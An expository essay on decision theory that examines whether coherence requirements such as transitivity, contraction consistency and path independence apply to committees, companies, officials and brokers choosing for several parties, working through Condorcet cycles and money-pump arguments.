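# Do coherence requirements on choice bind agents who act for several parties?

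## What do coherence requirements ask for, and what is it to choose for several parties?

Coherence requirements are rules about how an agent's preferences, or its choices, must fit together. They leave the agent free to want what it likes, so a person may prefer tea to coffee or coffee to tea. But someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea breaks a requirement, because those preferences run in a circle. Other requirements concern menus, the sets of options open to an agent. For example, a customer who would choose tea when offered tea or coffee should not switch to coffee on hearing that the café also has cocoa. Decision theorists, who study rational choice, developed these rules for a single person choosing on their own account. The best-known argument for the rules is the money pump, a series of offers, known in advance, through which an agent with circular preferences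 ends up paying for something it could have kept for free.

People often choose on behalf of others. Committees vote on budgets, companies sign leases, a hospital manager decides which patients to treat first, and a lawyer acts for one client in the morning and another in the afternoon. Scholars of collective decisions have known since the eighteenth century that a group can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A even when each member's preferences are orderly. Whether that is a fault in the group depends partly on which coherence requirement is meant, since some are far weaker than others, and partly on who is choosing.

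### Preferences

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a comparative evaluation belonging to an agent that "might be either an individual or a collective". The definition alone therefore does not exempt groups from coherence requirements.

The usual starting point is weak preference. An agent weakly prefers A to B if it finds A at least as good as B. It strictly prefers A to B if it weakly prefers A to B but not B to A, and it is indifferent between them if it weakly prefers each to the other. From here on, "prefers" means "strictly prefers".

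An agent may also be unable to say which of two outcomes would be worse, such as the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda, and yet deny that they are equally bad. Such an agent has incomplete preferences; preferences are complete when the agent can compare every pair of options. Bossert and Suzumura (2007), in *Non-deteriorating Choice Without Full Transitivity*, class completeness as a "richness" condition and distinguish it from what they call coherence properties. A coherence property only restricts how the comparisons an agent does make may combine, so an agent can leave many pairs unranked and still be coherent.

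Theorists discuss transitivity more than any other coherence property. Preferences are transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C. Suppose a tenant finds a flat by the river at least as good as one by the station, and the one by the station at least as good as one by the motorway. Transitivity then requires the tenant to find the river flat at least as good as the motorway flat.

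An old puzzle about a thousand cups of coffee raises a problem for transitivity, plausible as it looks. The first cup has no sugar, and each cup after it has one more grain than the one before. A drinker who dislikes sugar but cannot taste a one-grain difference is indifferent between each cup and the next. If indifference were transitive, the drinker would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but the drinker plainly prefers the first. These preferences are therefore not transitive. They also contain no cycle of strict preferences, because every strict preference is for a cup with less sugar.

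The coffee drinker still satisfies acyclicity, the weaker requirement that strict preferences never form a cycle, in which the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and so on, and then prefers the last option to A. Quasi-transitivity, which requires strict preference but not indifference to be transitive, is weaker than transitivity and stronger than acyclicity. For instance, someone who prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C has acyclic preferences that are not quasi-transitive.

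A preference cycle is more serious than a chain of imperceptible grains. The philosopher George Schumm described a shopper choosing among three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. She finds the green balls in boxes 1 and 2 equally attractive, and the blue balls too, but she likes the red ball in box 1 more, so she prefers box 1. In the same way, she prefers box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue one. Whichever box she takes, she prefers another, so her preferences give her no guidance about which to buy. Examples like this show that real people can have cyclic preferences, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they leave open whether a fully rational person could.

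### Choices from menus

Preferences are hard to observe, and some choosers may not have any in the ordinary sense, so theorists also state coherence requirements directly for choices. A choice function is a rule that gives, for each menu, the one or more options that the agent may choose from it. If a diner would accept either soup or salad but not pâté, the choice function for a menu of all three gives soup and salad.

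Contraction consistency, which the economist Amartya Sen labelled alpha, requires that an option choosable from a menu stay choosable when other options are removed. Brandt and Harrenstein (2009), in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, illustrate a violation with desserts. A diner offered apple pie or brownies chooses the pie, but on learning that there is also chocolate mousse, chooses the brownies. The brownies are therefore choosable from the menu of three, but not when the mousse is removed.

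Expansion consistency, or gamma, works in the other direction. It requires that an option choosable from each of two menus also be choosable from the two combined. A sensible-looking rule can fail this requirement. Suppose two friends will share one dessert, and they allow any dessert on the menu that is the favourite of at least one of them. One friend ranks brownies first, then pie, then mousse. The other ranks mousse first, then pie, then brownies. If the menu is pie and brownies, they may choose either, because each is one friend's favourite of the two. The same is true of pie and mousse. But if all three are on the menu, they may not choose pie, because it is nobody's favourite. The rule therefore breaks expansion consistency. It still satisfies contraction consistency, because a favourite on a long menu remains a favourite on any shorter menu that includes it.

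The rule also satisfies path independence, meaning that the final choice does not depend on how a menu is divided into stages. If the friends first consider pie and brownies, keep whatever survives, and then compare the survivors with the mousse, they end with brownies and mousse, just as if they had considered all three together. In symbols, with C(M) for the options choosable from menu M, the condition is that C(M ∪ N) = C(C(M) ∪ C(N)) for any two menus M and N. Kretz and Puppe (2025), in *Arrovian Independence and the Aggregation of Choice Functions*, recall a theorem of Aizerman and Malishevski that a choice function is path independent exactly when it can be built as the friends built theirs, by listing some rankings and allowing the top option of each. Kretz and Puppe suggest thinking of the rankings as the "multiple selves" of one decision-maker. In the friends' case the rankings belong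 to two different people, so choices can be coherent in this sense without a single ranking behind them.

Sen's remaining condition, beta, is about options that tie. If X and Y are both choosable from a menu, then when options are added to the menu, either both remain choosable or neither does. Suppose a party can walk to three restaurants and finds two of them, X and Y, equally acceptable. If a car puts two more restaurants within reach, the party may drop both X and Y, but not just one of them.

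The coffee drinker fails this test. Suppose the smallest difference the drinker can taste is 100 grains. Offered a cup with 99 grains and a cup with 100, the drinker would accept either. If an unsweetened cup is added, the drinker can tell it from the cup with 100 grains but not from the cup with 99, so the cup with 100 grains is no longer acceptable and the cup with 99 still is.

Suppose an agent has a choice for every finite menu. Sen proved in 1971 that the agent's choice function satisfies alpha and gamma if and only if there is a complete and acyclic preference relation such that an option is choosable from a menu just when the agent prefers nothing else on that menu to it. The agent's choices from two-option menus determine this relation. Alpha ensures that an option choosable from a longer menu is also choosable when paired with any other option on that menu. Gamma ensures that an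 option choosable in all of those pairs is choosable from the longer menu.

A choice function satisfies both alpha and beta if and only if the agent chooses whatever ranks highest among the available options, according to preferences that are complete and transitive, with ties allowed. Economists usually call the pair the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, if an agent ever chooses X when Y is available, then X is choosable from any menu that contains X and from which Y is choosable. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved the link between the axiom and such preferences in 1959.

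The coffee drinker shows how the two results differ. The drinker's choices satisfy alpha and gamma, and each follows from comparing cups two at a time, but no single ranking of the cups from best to worst produces them. This difference disappears when the choice function never leaves a tie, because, as Kretz and Puppe note, alpha alone is then enough for a complete ranking. A body whose rules force it to name one winner each time must therefore behave as though it had ranked every option if it satisfies alpha, the mildest-looking of Sen's conditions.

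### Ann, Bea and Cal

Suppose three people must together choose one of three options. Ann ranks A first, then B, then C. Bea ranks B first, then C, then A. Cal ranks C first, then A, then B. Each person's ranking is complete and transitive, and if any one of them chose alone, the choices would satisfy every condition above. Now suppose they vote on the options two at a time.

| Vote between | Ann | Bea | Cal | Result |
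|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | A | A wins, 2 to 1 |
| B and C | B | B | C | B wins, 2 to 1 |
| A and C | A | C | C | C wins, 2 to 1 |

A majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet published this example in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* presents it with a population split into thirds. The preferences form a cycle like the shopper's, with people in place of colours. But the shopper could reach her cycle only because she compared the boxes one colour at a time and treated small differences as ties, and nobody in the group of three has done that.

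The majority preference fails acyclicity, the weakest of the properties that Bossert and Suzumura list, so replacing transitivity with a weaker property from that list does not help. The same problem arises for choices. Suppose the three let the majority decide every vote between two options and also want to be able to choose when all three options are available. If they allow A, they break contraction consistency, because A is not choosable when B is removed and only A and C remain. B fails in the same way against A, and C against B. Declaring a three-way tie does not help, because it makes all three options choosable from the full menu, and each of them loses one of the votes between two options. As long as majorities settle the pairs, the group can keep contraction consistency only by refusing to choose from the full menu.

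Another voting method may always produce an answer and still have this problem. Kretz and Puppe work through a committee of seven that uses the Borda count, in which voters give more points to options they rank higher. In terms of the present example, two members share Ann's ranking, two share Cal's and three share Bea's. With two points for first place, one for second and none for third, B gets 8 points, C gets 7 and A gets 6, so B wins. If C then withdraws, four of the seven members prefer A to B, so A wins. Removing a losing option has changed the winner, just as it changed the diner's choice from brownies to pie. Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 extended the difficulty well beyond any particular voting rule by showing that no procedure that meets a few mild-looking conditions can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a collective ranking.

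### Four ways of acting for several parties

It does not follow that Ann, Bea and Cal have been irrational, or that someone acting for them would be. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking at something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. If that is right, the same pattern (A over B, B over C, C over A) might be a failing in one chooser but not in another. At least four kinds of chooser could produce it on behalf of these three people. An agent's principals are the people or bodies it chooses for.

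One way to choose for several parties is for a group to decide by a procedure. Ann, Bea and Cal might vote, for example, with majorities preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. This cycle results from how the votes add up, and no person holds the circular preference. One may doubt whether "the group prefers A to B" means anything more than that A got two votes. If it doesn't, a rule about rational preference doesn't apply to the group. On the other hand, the members have to live with the outcomes, and their procedure could lead them through a series of reversals that leaves them worse off.

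The three might also set up a company, which signs contracts, owns property and answers for its debts in its own name. The company is then a single party that can make a loss, and outsiders deal with it much as they would with a person. Philosophers disagree about whether it has preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mentalist view, on which preferences are states of mind and institutions have none, although their behaviour may look like choice from a preference relation. Functionalists think that anything that plays the role of a preference in weighing options and moving the agent to act is a preference, so they can hold the company to the same standard as Ann. A mentalist needs some other reason to object to a cycle in the company's conduct, perhaps the money it costs.

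A third chooser is one person who weighs the claims of many, such as an official who must pick A, B or C for Ann, Bea and Cal. The official has a single mind and makes their own judgement, which looks much closer to the case for which decision theorists devised the rules. The official also need not count votes. Sen has argued that a planner who ranks outcomes by how good they are for society may, and perhaps must, use more than people's rankings, for instance comparisons of how much each person stands to gain. In *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) traces this approach to Jeremy Bentham, whose utilitarian followers added up the welfare of everyone affected, and contrasts it with Condorcet's voting tradition. An official who adds up gains will never produce a cycle, since totals can always be put in order. But an official may believe that justice requires something other than adding,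 such as comparing people's claims afresh for each pair of options, and cycles can then return. This official would defend the cycle by appealing to what they owe Ann, Bea and Cal, whereas the committee could reply that no mind held the preference.

Finally, one agent may serve different principals in turn. On Monday a broker acting for Ann takes A over B. On Tuesday, acting for Bea, the broker takes B over C. On Wednesday, acting for Cal, the broker takes C over A. Anyone who recorded the three purchases without knowing about the clients would conclude that the broker's preferences go in a circle. Yet the broker did what the client wanted each day, and could have avoided the cycle only by giving one of them the option that client liked less. The cycle need not leave anyone worse off if Ann, Bea and Cal each keep what the broker bought for them. But suppose the three share a single holding,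 which starts as A, and the broker pays a fee for each exchange. If the broker swaps A for C on Cal's instructions, C for B on Bea's and B for A on Ann's, they end up with A again and three fees to pay.

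## Why are cyclic preferences held to be irrational in one person?

The broker's three clients paid three fees and ended up with the holding they started with, although none of them had circular preferences. Someone who pays such fees by following only their own preferences cannot blame the loss on a disagreement with anybody else. *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes 1955) gave the example that the later debate grew out of, and credited the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation.

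### Three job contracts

A head of department offers Mr S a choice of three jobs: full professor at $5,000 (A), associate professor at $5,500 (B) or assistant professor at $6,000 (C). Mr S prefers A to B and B to C because in each case the extra prestige outweighs the small difference in salary. But he prefers C to A because the difference in salary between them is large enough to outweigh the difference in rank.

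Each comparison looks sensible by itself, but Davidson and colleagues held that the reasons could never be good enough to justify all three together. Their main objection, which did not involve money, was that Mr S cannot make a rational choice. They proposed that a choice is rational only if the chooser prefers no other option to the one chosen. Mr S, like the shopper with her boxes of ornaments, always prefers another option. They then added a story about money. The head of department, who knows what Mr S prefers, offers him B instead of C for a small payment, and Mr S pays $25. He pays another $25 to move from B to A. The head then offers him C, which he prefers to A, for a further payment.

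Davidson and colleagues agreed that they would reconsider their verdict if there were evidence that Mr S had changed his mind between trades. They suggested treating a preference as a disposition that lasts for some time, and particular choices as only evidence of it. They ascribed such dispositions to "individuals (or firms, families, countries)", so they did not confine the requirement to single people.

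Later writers usually charge Mr S only once, since one pointless payment is enough. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls one option a souring of another if it is certainly worse in one respect that the agent cares about and the same in all others. Here A-minus, the full professorship less $25, is a souring of A. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who prefers A to B also prefers some souring of A to B, though perhaps only a very slight one. Otherwise Mr S could escape every pump by never being willing to pay for anything. Given this assumption, he prefers A to A-minus, A-minus to B, B to C, and C to both A and A-minus.

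In the now-standard money pump, Mr S starts with A. The head of department will offer him C for A, then B for C, then A-minus for B, stopping as soon as he refuses an offer. Each trade, on its own, gives Mr S something he prefers to what he has. If he makes all three, he has paid $25 to end up with the job he started with.

### How foresight stops the pump

In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick objected that a person who foresees the later offers need not accept the trades. Supposing that Mr S doesn't know about those offers does not answer the objection, because anyone can lose money to somebody who knows more than they do without being irrational. A convincing money pump therefore has to work on a person who knows the whole series of offers in advance.

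Mr S can use this knowledge to reason by backward induction, which means predicting what he would choose at each later step and choosing now accordingly. At the last step, if he held B and the head offered A-minus, he would accept, because he prefers A-minus to B. Trading C for B would therefore leave him with A-minus. He prefers C to A-minus, so he would refuse that trade and keep C. This means that trading A for C at the start would leave him with C, which he prefers to A. He makes that one trade and stops, having paid nothing.

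*Money Pump with Foresight* (Rabinowicz 2000) shows that this result is general. In any pump that ends when the person refuses a trade, someone who reasons backward will never finish with something they like less than what they started with. They foresee where the first trade would lead, and they would refuse it if they liked that outcome less than what they already had.

Backward induction relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that what is rational at a choice point depends only on what the agent can still reach from it. When Mr S predicts that he would swap B for A-minus, he compares those two options and ignores that he once had A for nothing. Ignoring this does him no harm in the standard pump.

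### Offers that come back

Rabinowicz had argued that foresight defeats the pump, but in 1997 he found a way to make it work again by supposing that the exploiter is persistent. The head now makes exactly three offers, each depending on what Mr S holds at the time. The head offers C if Mr S holds A, B if he holds C, and A-minus if he holds B. A refusal no longer ends the series, because the head repeats the offer at the next stage.

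Three trades lead to A-minus, two lead to B, one leads to C, and if Mr S refuses every offer he keeps A. He will accept the last offer whatever he holds, because it always gives him something he prefers. So at the middle offer he knows he will make one more trade. If he holds C by then, accepting leads to A-minus and refusing leads to B, so he accepts. If he still holds A, accepting leads to B and refusing leads to C, so he accepts again. At the opening offer, then, accepting leads to A-minus and refusing leads to B. He accepts because he prefers A-minus to B, and he ends up paying for the job he already had, as he knew he would from the start.

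Rabinowicz's version charges a fee at every trade. He proved the result for cycles of any length and any number of rounds, as long as the small fees never reverse the preferences.

The difficulty is that, to work out what refusing the opening offer would lead to, Mr S must predict how he would act after refusing it. But refusing is irrational if backward induction is correct, and a person who has just acted irrationally has some reason to doubt that they will act rationally next time. Dougherty points out in *A Deluxe Money Pump* that this doubt grows after two refusals in a row. Two lapses look more like a tendency and are harder to explain away as an isolated mistake.

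Gustafsson shows how such doubts can block the pump. Suppose Mr S expects that if he accepted the opening offer he would then blunder and stay with C, while if he refused it he would end up with B. He prefers B to C, so given these expectations it would be irrational to accept. The blunders he expects would therefore follow only an irrational act, and expecting them is consistent with the theory. Ruling them out requires the demanding assumption that a rational person would stay rational, and would keep trusting themselves to be rational, even after acting irrationally.

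Dougherty's own remedy does not use backward induction. Jones has circular preferences among ice creams and holds a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate. She can swap vanilla and a little money for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. She prefers making each swap to declining it, whatever she does about the other two. So she makes all three and ends up with the same three pints and less money.

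Dougherty acknowledges that the argument works only if the goods come in units and the customer's tastes do not depend on how much she already has. It also assumes that making one swap does not affect whether she makes the next. The argument does not apply to Mr S, who can hold only one job.

### Paying up front

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, found a simpler decision tree by reversing the order of the offers. In their Upfront Money Pump, Mr S again starts with A, but the offers now stop as soon as he accepts one. The head of department first offers to let him keep A for $25, which amounts to taking A-minus. If he refuses, the head offers B, and if he refuses B, the head offers C. If he also refuses C, he keeps A and pays nothing.

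| Choice point | If he accepts | If he refuses, he expects | He chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Take A-minus or go on | A-minus | B | A-minus |
| 2. Take B or go on | B | C | B |
| 3. Take C or keep A | C | A | C |

Backward induction starts with the last offer, at the bottom of the table. Mr S would accept C there, because he prefers it to A. He knows this when the head offers B, so he is then choosing between B and C, and he would take B. He also knows this at the start, so his first choice is between A-minus and B. He prefers A-minus and hands over the $25, although he could have kept both A and the money by refusing all three offers.

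At every point in this tree, backward induction recommends the choice that ends the series. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call such a tree BI-terminating, and this property lets them defend the result with a weaker assumption about future rationality. They assume only that if Mr S has done nothing irrational so far, he is still rational and still trusts himself to be rational at later points he can reach without acting irrationally.

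The argument is a proof by contradiction. Suppose it were rational for Mr S to refuse A-minus. He would then face the offer of B having made no irrational choices. If it were also rational to refuse B, he would still have made none when the head offered C, and he would take C. But he could foresee this when deciding about B, and he prefers B to C, so refusing B would be irrational. Therefore, if refusing A-minus is rational, he will go on to take B. He can foresee that too, and he prefers A-minus to B, so refusing A-minus is irrational, which contradicts the supposition.

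The proof does not depend on what Mr S would do after an irrational choice. The same reasoning fails for the repeated offers, because we would have to show that accepting the opening offer leads to A-minus, and Mr S has two further choices to make after accepting. If accepting were irrational, we could not use the weaker assumption to predict those choices.

The loss can be large. Suppose Mr S prefers each job to the next even when it costs him a cent more, however much the two jobs cost. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz lengthen the series so that each offer costs a cent less than the one before. By the same reasoning, he pays more than a million dollars at the start to keep a job he could have kept for nothing.

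Mr S might object that he never had the option of keeping A. At the start he could not make his later self turn down B and C, so he took the best outcome he could get. Gustafsson accepts that the opening payment is rational given the preferences. He criticizes the preferences themselves, because only they, and no other person, prevent Mr S from keeping A.

### Sticking to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen argued in 1990 that what he called resolute choice is a better policy than backward induction. A resolute person compares the outcomes of all the plans open to them, picks a plan whose outcome is worth having, and carries it out even at points where they would otherwise have chosen differently. Mr S could resolve to refuse every offer. When the head finally offered C, he would turn it down and keep A without paying anything. On this view, what he should do about C depends on his earlier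 plan as well as on the two jobs still open to him, so a defender of resolute choice may have to reject decision-tree separability.

Gustafsson questions how Mr S could keep to this plan. If he turns down C while still preferring it, he chooses against his own preference, all things considered. He made the plan to avoid paying $25, but once the head offers C there is no charge left to avoid, so the plan no longer serves its purpose. If adopting the plan instead changes his preferences so that he now likes A best, he escapes only by giving up his cyclic preferences, which does not defend them against their critics.

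A third possibility is that the plan leaves Mr S unable to accept C. Gustafsson replies that Mr S then has an option that was missing from the original tree, which is to bind himself in advance. If we add that option, we can also attach a cost to it that is high enough that Mr S would rather not use it.

Rabinowicz disagrees with this last reply. He argues that a resolute agent is not a robot, because it can deviate at each new offer and decides to carry on, so the decision tree is unchanged. But he does not think rationality requires resoluteness. He regards resoluteness as a capacity for self-control over time, which people have to different degrees and can train. It is good to have, but someone who lacks it can still decide rationally at each moment, given what they believe they will do later.

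A resolute person also needs an outcome to aim for. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if at least one of its options is worth choosing when all of them are available, and vicious if none is. Resoluteness can keep Mr S from paying if his cycle is benign, but if it is vicious he has no plan to stick to. Backward induction leads him to pay in either case, because at each point he compares only two outcomes and never has to choose from the whole set.

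A person could therefore have circular preferences and never lose money to an exploiter. Cubitt and Sugden (2001), in *On Money Pumps*, prove a much more general result: behaviour can meet their formal definition of invulnerability to money pumps while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. This holds even when they add a requirement they call maximal opportunism, and they need two further conditions to derive a choice function based on a ranking. Invulnerability to money pumps is therefore weak evidence of coherence, even if vulnerability is a sign of incoherence. Gustafsson's argument gets further because it starts from preferences, holds them fixed, and assumes that the person consults nothing else at each choice point. People who let their choices depend on how they reached that point can escape the argument, but they then have to explain why the route should matter.

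### Redescribing the options

One such account is that the route is part of the outcome. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, discusses a case from the philosopher John Broome that makes the idea plausible. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to visiting Rome. He explains that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would be cowardly, but passing up Rome would not. Described more closely, he has four options, because staying at home when he could have visited Rome is a different option from staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering. His preferences among these four contain no cycle.

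Mr S could try the same argument. He might grant that he prefers A-minus to B but deny that he prefers A-minus-when-he-could-have-kept-A to B. He would then refuse to pay.

Broome saw that redescribing options to remove a cycle needs a limit. If people may split an option in two whenever they seem to have a cycle, nobody can break the rule against cycles. He proposed counting two outcomes as different only if a rational person may prefer one to the other. Gustafsson uses a similar principle, on which two outcomes count as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. Maurice may reasonably care about being a coward, but hardly about which trip was the alternative. So one of his options is staying at home without being a coward. If he prefers this to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to this, he has a cycle that redescription will not remove.

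Gustafsson applies the same test and finds that Mr S has no good reason to mind missing the chance to keep A. When the head asks for $25, Mr S already knows that he will not end up with A, since he would take B at the next offer. The loss of A is a sunk cost, so it should not affect the choice between A-minus and B.

This reply depends on a judgement about what it makes sense to care about, and Gustafsson acknowledges that it departs from a purely formal theory of rationality. The judgement is easy to accept in Mr S's case, where the only extra feature of the outcome is that he missed a bargain. It is less obvious that a reasonable chooser could never care about any feature of an outcome's history. Those who think some such features matter can accept the rule against cycles and still deny that a given pattern of choices breaks it.

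### Is the lost money the fault?

Defenders of the money-pump argument hold that cyclic preferences are irrational even if no one ever exploits them. If the argument were only a warning about lost money, one could answer it by avoiding exploiters, and few people ever meet one who knows their preferences. Levy quotes the philosopher David Lewis on Dutch books, sets of bets that together guarantee a loss. In Lewis's view, a person open to a Dutch book holds two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction, which is irrational whether or not a bookmaker ever turns up. Gustafsson similarly argues, about money pumps, that whether people are rational should not depend on the situation they happen to be in, so preferences that would force them to act irrationally in some possible situation are irrational in every situation.

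If exploitability is only a symptom, we should be able to describe the fault without mentioning exploitation. Gustafsson tried to do this in 2013 with a version of the argument that has no sequence of trades. Mr S chooses once from all three jobs, and whichever he takes, he prefers another. Davidson and colleagues had begun with a similar complaint.

Levy objects that preferences between pairs need not settle what a person prefers when all three options are available. Maurice may happily go to Rome when he has all three. Mr S might pick at random, or take the wider choice as a reason to think again. To conclude that any choice would leave him dissatisfied, one must assume that he should reject from the larger menu any option he rejects in a pair. This assumption is close to contraction consistency.

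Levy concludes that the version without a sequence is no improvement on the original. His objection has less force against the Upfront Money Pump, where Mr S never has to choose among three outcomes at once. He chooses between two at each point, and he has already admitted to his preferences over pairs. So the sequence strengthens the argument, which would be surprising if it only dramatised a fault that was already plain.

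However, a disappointing sequence of choices does not always point to a fault. Gustafsson describes someone who prefers more money to less and faces an endless series of offers. Each offer adds to their gains, but if they never stop accepting, they must give everything back and pay a penalty. Wherever they stop, they could have had more by stopping later. They cannot avoid passing up a sure gain, even though nothing is wrong with their preferences. Gustafsson therefore rests his case on paying for what one could have kept for free, which is narrower than ending up with less than one might have had.

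Rabinowicz doubts that even this proves irrationality. He argues that we can assess an attitude by its grounds as well as its consequences, and Mr S had a decent reason for each of his comparisons. Someone who expects to be brainwashed next week may reasonably distrust the opinions they will then hold, even though a bookmaker who deals with them both before and after can exploit the difference. Rabinowicz concedes that the parallel is imperfect, because Mr S expects no such deterioration and knows that his preferences will not change. Twenty years later, he and Gustafsson left open whether vulnerability to their improved pump shows that cyclic preferences are irrational.

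The question is still open in the recent literature. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, consider people who would rather bet on an urn in which half the balls are red than on an urn of unknown mixture, whichever colour they must bet on in the second urn. They argue that, under general conditions, such people are vulnerable to money pumps. Like the Upfront pump, their argument doesn't assume that people expect to choose rationally after an irrational choice. But they conclude only that the preferences are irrational if it is irrational to be vulnerable to a pump.

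### What the argument assumes about the chooser

Rabinowicz offers another comparison, in which no one's opinions deteriorate. A husband and wife own things in common, and each can trade them without asking the other. The wife prefers B to A and A to C, and the husband prefers C to B. If they start with A, an exploiter can trade her B for A, then trade him C for B, and then trade her A for C, charging a fee each time. The couple end up with A again, having paid three fees, although neither has cyclic preferences. Rabinowicz thinks it would be good for them to coordinate, but that neither is irrational for failing to. He sees no essential difference between the couple and one person at different times.

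The philosopher Brian Hedden has similarly defended cyclic choosers by comparing a person's successive selves to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players who each choose sensibly reach a result that both like less than one they could have reached together. Gustafsson answers that the dilemma arises only because the players want different things. Mr S wants the same things at every choice point and knows what he has already done, so one would expect him to be able to coordinate with himself.

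This answer depends on Mr S being one person, as do other steps in the argument. They amount to three premises:

1. The chooser has the same preferences at every node, that is, at every choice point in the tree. Backward induction itself needs only correct predictions, and Mr S could predict a stranger's choices just as well as his own. But if a stranger with different preferences chose between C and A, the loss would no longer show that anything was wrong with the preferences of the person who paid.

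2. There is one chooser who could have done otherwise throughout. Gustafsson condemns paying for A only when the agent has, from the start, an available plan of walking away from every offer, by which he means a plan that the agent could intentionally follow to the end. Mr S has such a plan, since each refusal would be his own. Someone who makes only the opening choice, and leaves the rest to others, may not.

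3. The loss counts as a loss by the chooser's own lights. A souring is worse in a respect that the agent cares about, and Gustafsson notes that there is nothing irrational about giving money away if one does not prefer to have more of it. Mr S pays the $25 himself and would rather have kept it.

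## Why should a choice not depend on what else is on the menu?

Mr S carried his preferences from one choice point to the next, so he could judge the job he ended up with by his own standard. For a committee or a broker, we may have only a record of what it chose from each menu. Contraction and expansion consistency apply directly to such records, whether or not the chooser has a mind. Contraction consistency is also close to the assumption that Levy found missing from the non-sequential money-pump argument.

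### Reasons that carry over from one menu to another

Dong (2021), in *Local Rationalizability and Choice Consistency*, explains contraction and expansion consistency through the example of Carl, who needs a car to get to work. He can afford a BMW, a Citroën or a Dacia, and would be happy with either the BMW or the Dacia. If someone else buys the Dacia before he decides, it would be odd for Carl to refuse the BMW, because whatever made it good enough is still true of it and he has one fewer alternative. This is the case for contraction consistency. The case for expansion consistency is similar. If Carl would take an Audi when the alternative is the BMW, and also when it is the Citroën, we expect him to take the Audi when all three are available, because the longer menu contains no car that he hasn't already compared with it.

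Both arguments assume that a choice from a long menu comes from comparing options two at a time, and that each comparison comes out the same whatever else is available. Someone who rejects that assumption will not find them persuasive. But anyone who accepts contraction consistency, and who has to choose something from every menu, must give up cyclic choices between pairs. The problem that Ann, Bea and Cal had with their majority votes arises for any such agent, as a three-line proof shows:

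1. Suppose an agent chooses only A from {A, B}, only B from {B, C} and only C from {A, C}, and can choose some option, X, from {A, B, C}.
2. Whichever option X is, the full menu contains another option, Y, that the agent chooses over X when only those two are available.
3. So X is choosable from the full menu but not from {X, Y}, which breaks contraction consistency.

The proof doesn't involve preferences, money or a series of offers, so it applies to Mr S as well as to a group. However, it shows only that cyclic choices are incompatible with contraction consistency. We still need a reason to keep contraction consistency and give up cyclic choices.

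### Who sets the order of the choices?

One reason is that other people can steer an inconsistent chooser. Suppose Mr S still prefers job A to B, B to C, and C to A. The head of department lets him choose between two of the three jobs, and then between the job he picked and the remaining one. The head can determine which job Mr S ends up with by choosing which two to offer first.

| First choice | Job added afterwards | Result if he takes each pair as it comes | Result if he looks ahead |
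|---|---|---|---|
| B or C | A | A | C |
| A or C | B | B | A |
| A or B | C | C | B |

In the first row, if Mr S picks what he prefers at each stage, he takes B and then swaps it for A. If he looks ahead, he sees that he would end up with A if he picked B but would keep C if he picked C, so he picks C. Foresight changes which order produces which job, but in both columns the head can get Mr S into any of the three jobs by choosing the right order. The complaint is that the head has made Mr S's decision for him, even though Mr S pays no fee and nobody deceives him.

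Path independence is meant to exclude this. It requires that dividing a menu into stages make no difference to the final choice. Plott (1973) gave several sets of axioms for it and discussed what they mean for social choice. Mr S cannot satisfy path independence. If he first narrows down B and C, only B survives, and A then beats B, so A should be the only job he may choose from the full menu. But if he first narrows down A and C, only C survives, and B then beats C, so B should be the only one.

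Stewart (2020), in *Weak Pseudo-Rationalizability*, notes that path independence is equivalent to contraction consistency together with Aizerman's axiom. Under this axiom, removing options that the agent would not have chosen never makes a new option choosable. The committee of seven that used the Borda count violated it, because the winner changed from B to A when C, a losing option, withdrew. In Dong's version, Carl would buy the BMW if the only alternative were the Citroën. If a dealer then adds a Dacia that Carl doesn't want, we expect him still to be willing to buy the BMW. Dong concedes that this reasoning is more far-fetched than that for the first two conditions.

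Path independence removes only part of the worry about steering. It concerns the whole set of options that survive each stage, so it protects an agent who can keep all of them until the end. If an agent must pick a single option at each stage, the final choice may still depend on the order in which the options are considered.

### One agent and two rankings

Dora and Evan ask an agent to rent one holiday house for both of them. Dora ranks a house by the sea (Y) first, then one by a lake (X), then one in the mountains (Z). Evan ranks them in the reverse order. The agent may take any house that Dora or Evan ranks first among those available, the same rule the two friends used for their dessert.

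| Houses available | Dora's favourite | Evan's favourite | The agent may take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea, lake | Sea | Lake | Either |
| Lake, mountains | Lake | Mountains | Either |
| Sea, mountains | Sea | Mountains | Either |
| All three | Sea | Mountains | Sea or mountains |

The lake house plays the same role as the friends' pie, so the agent, like the friends, violates expansion consistency but satisfies contraction consistency.

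Path independence holds too. Suppose the agent divides any menu into two parts, chooses from each, and then chooses again from the houses selected. Dora's favourite on the whole menu is also her favourite in whichever part contains it, so it is selected at the first stage. It is still her favourite at the second stage, because every house there comes from the original menu. The same is true of Evan's favourite, so the agent may take the same houses at the end as in a single choice from the whole menu.

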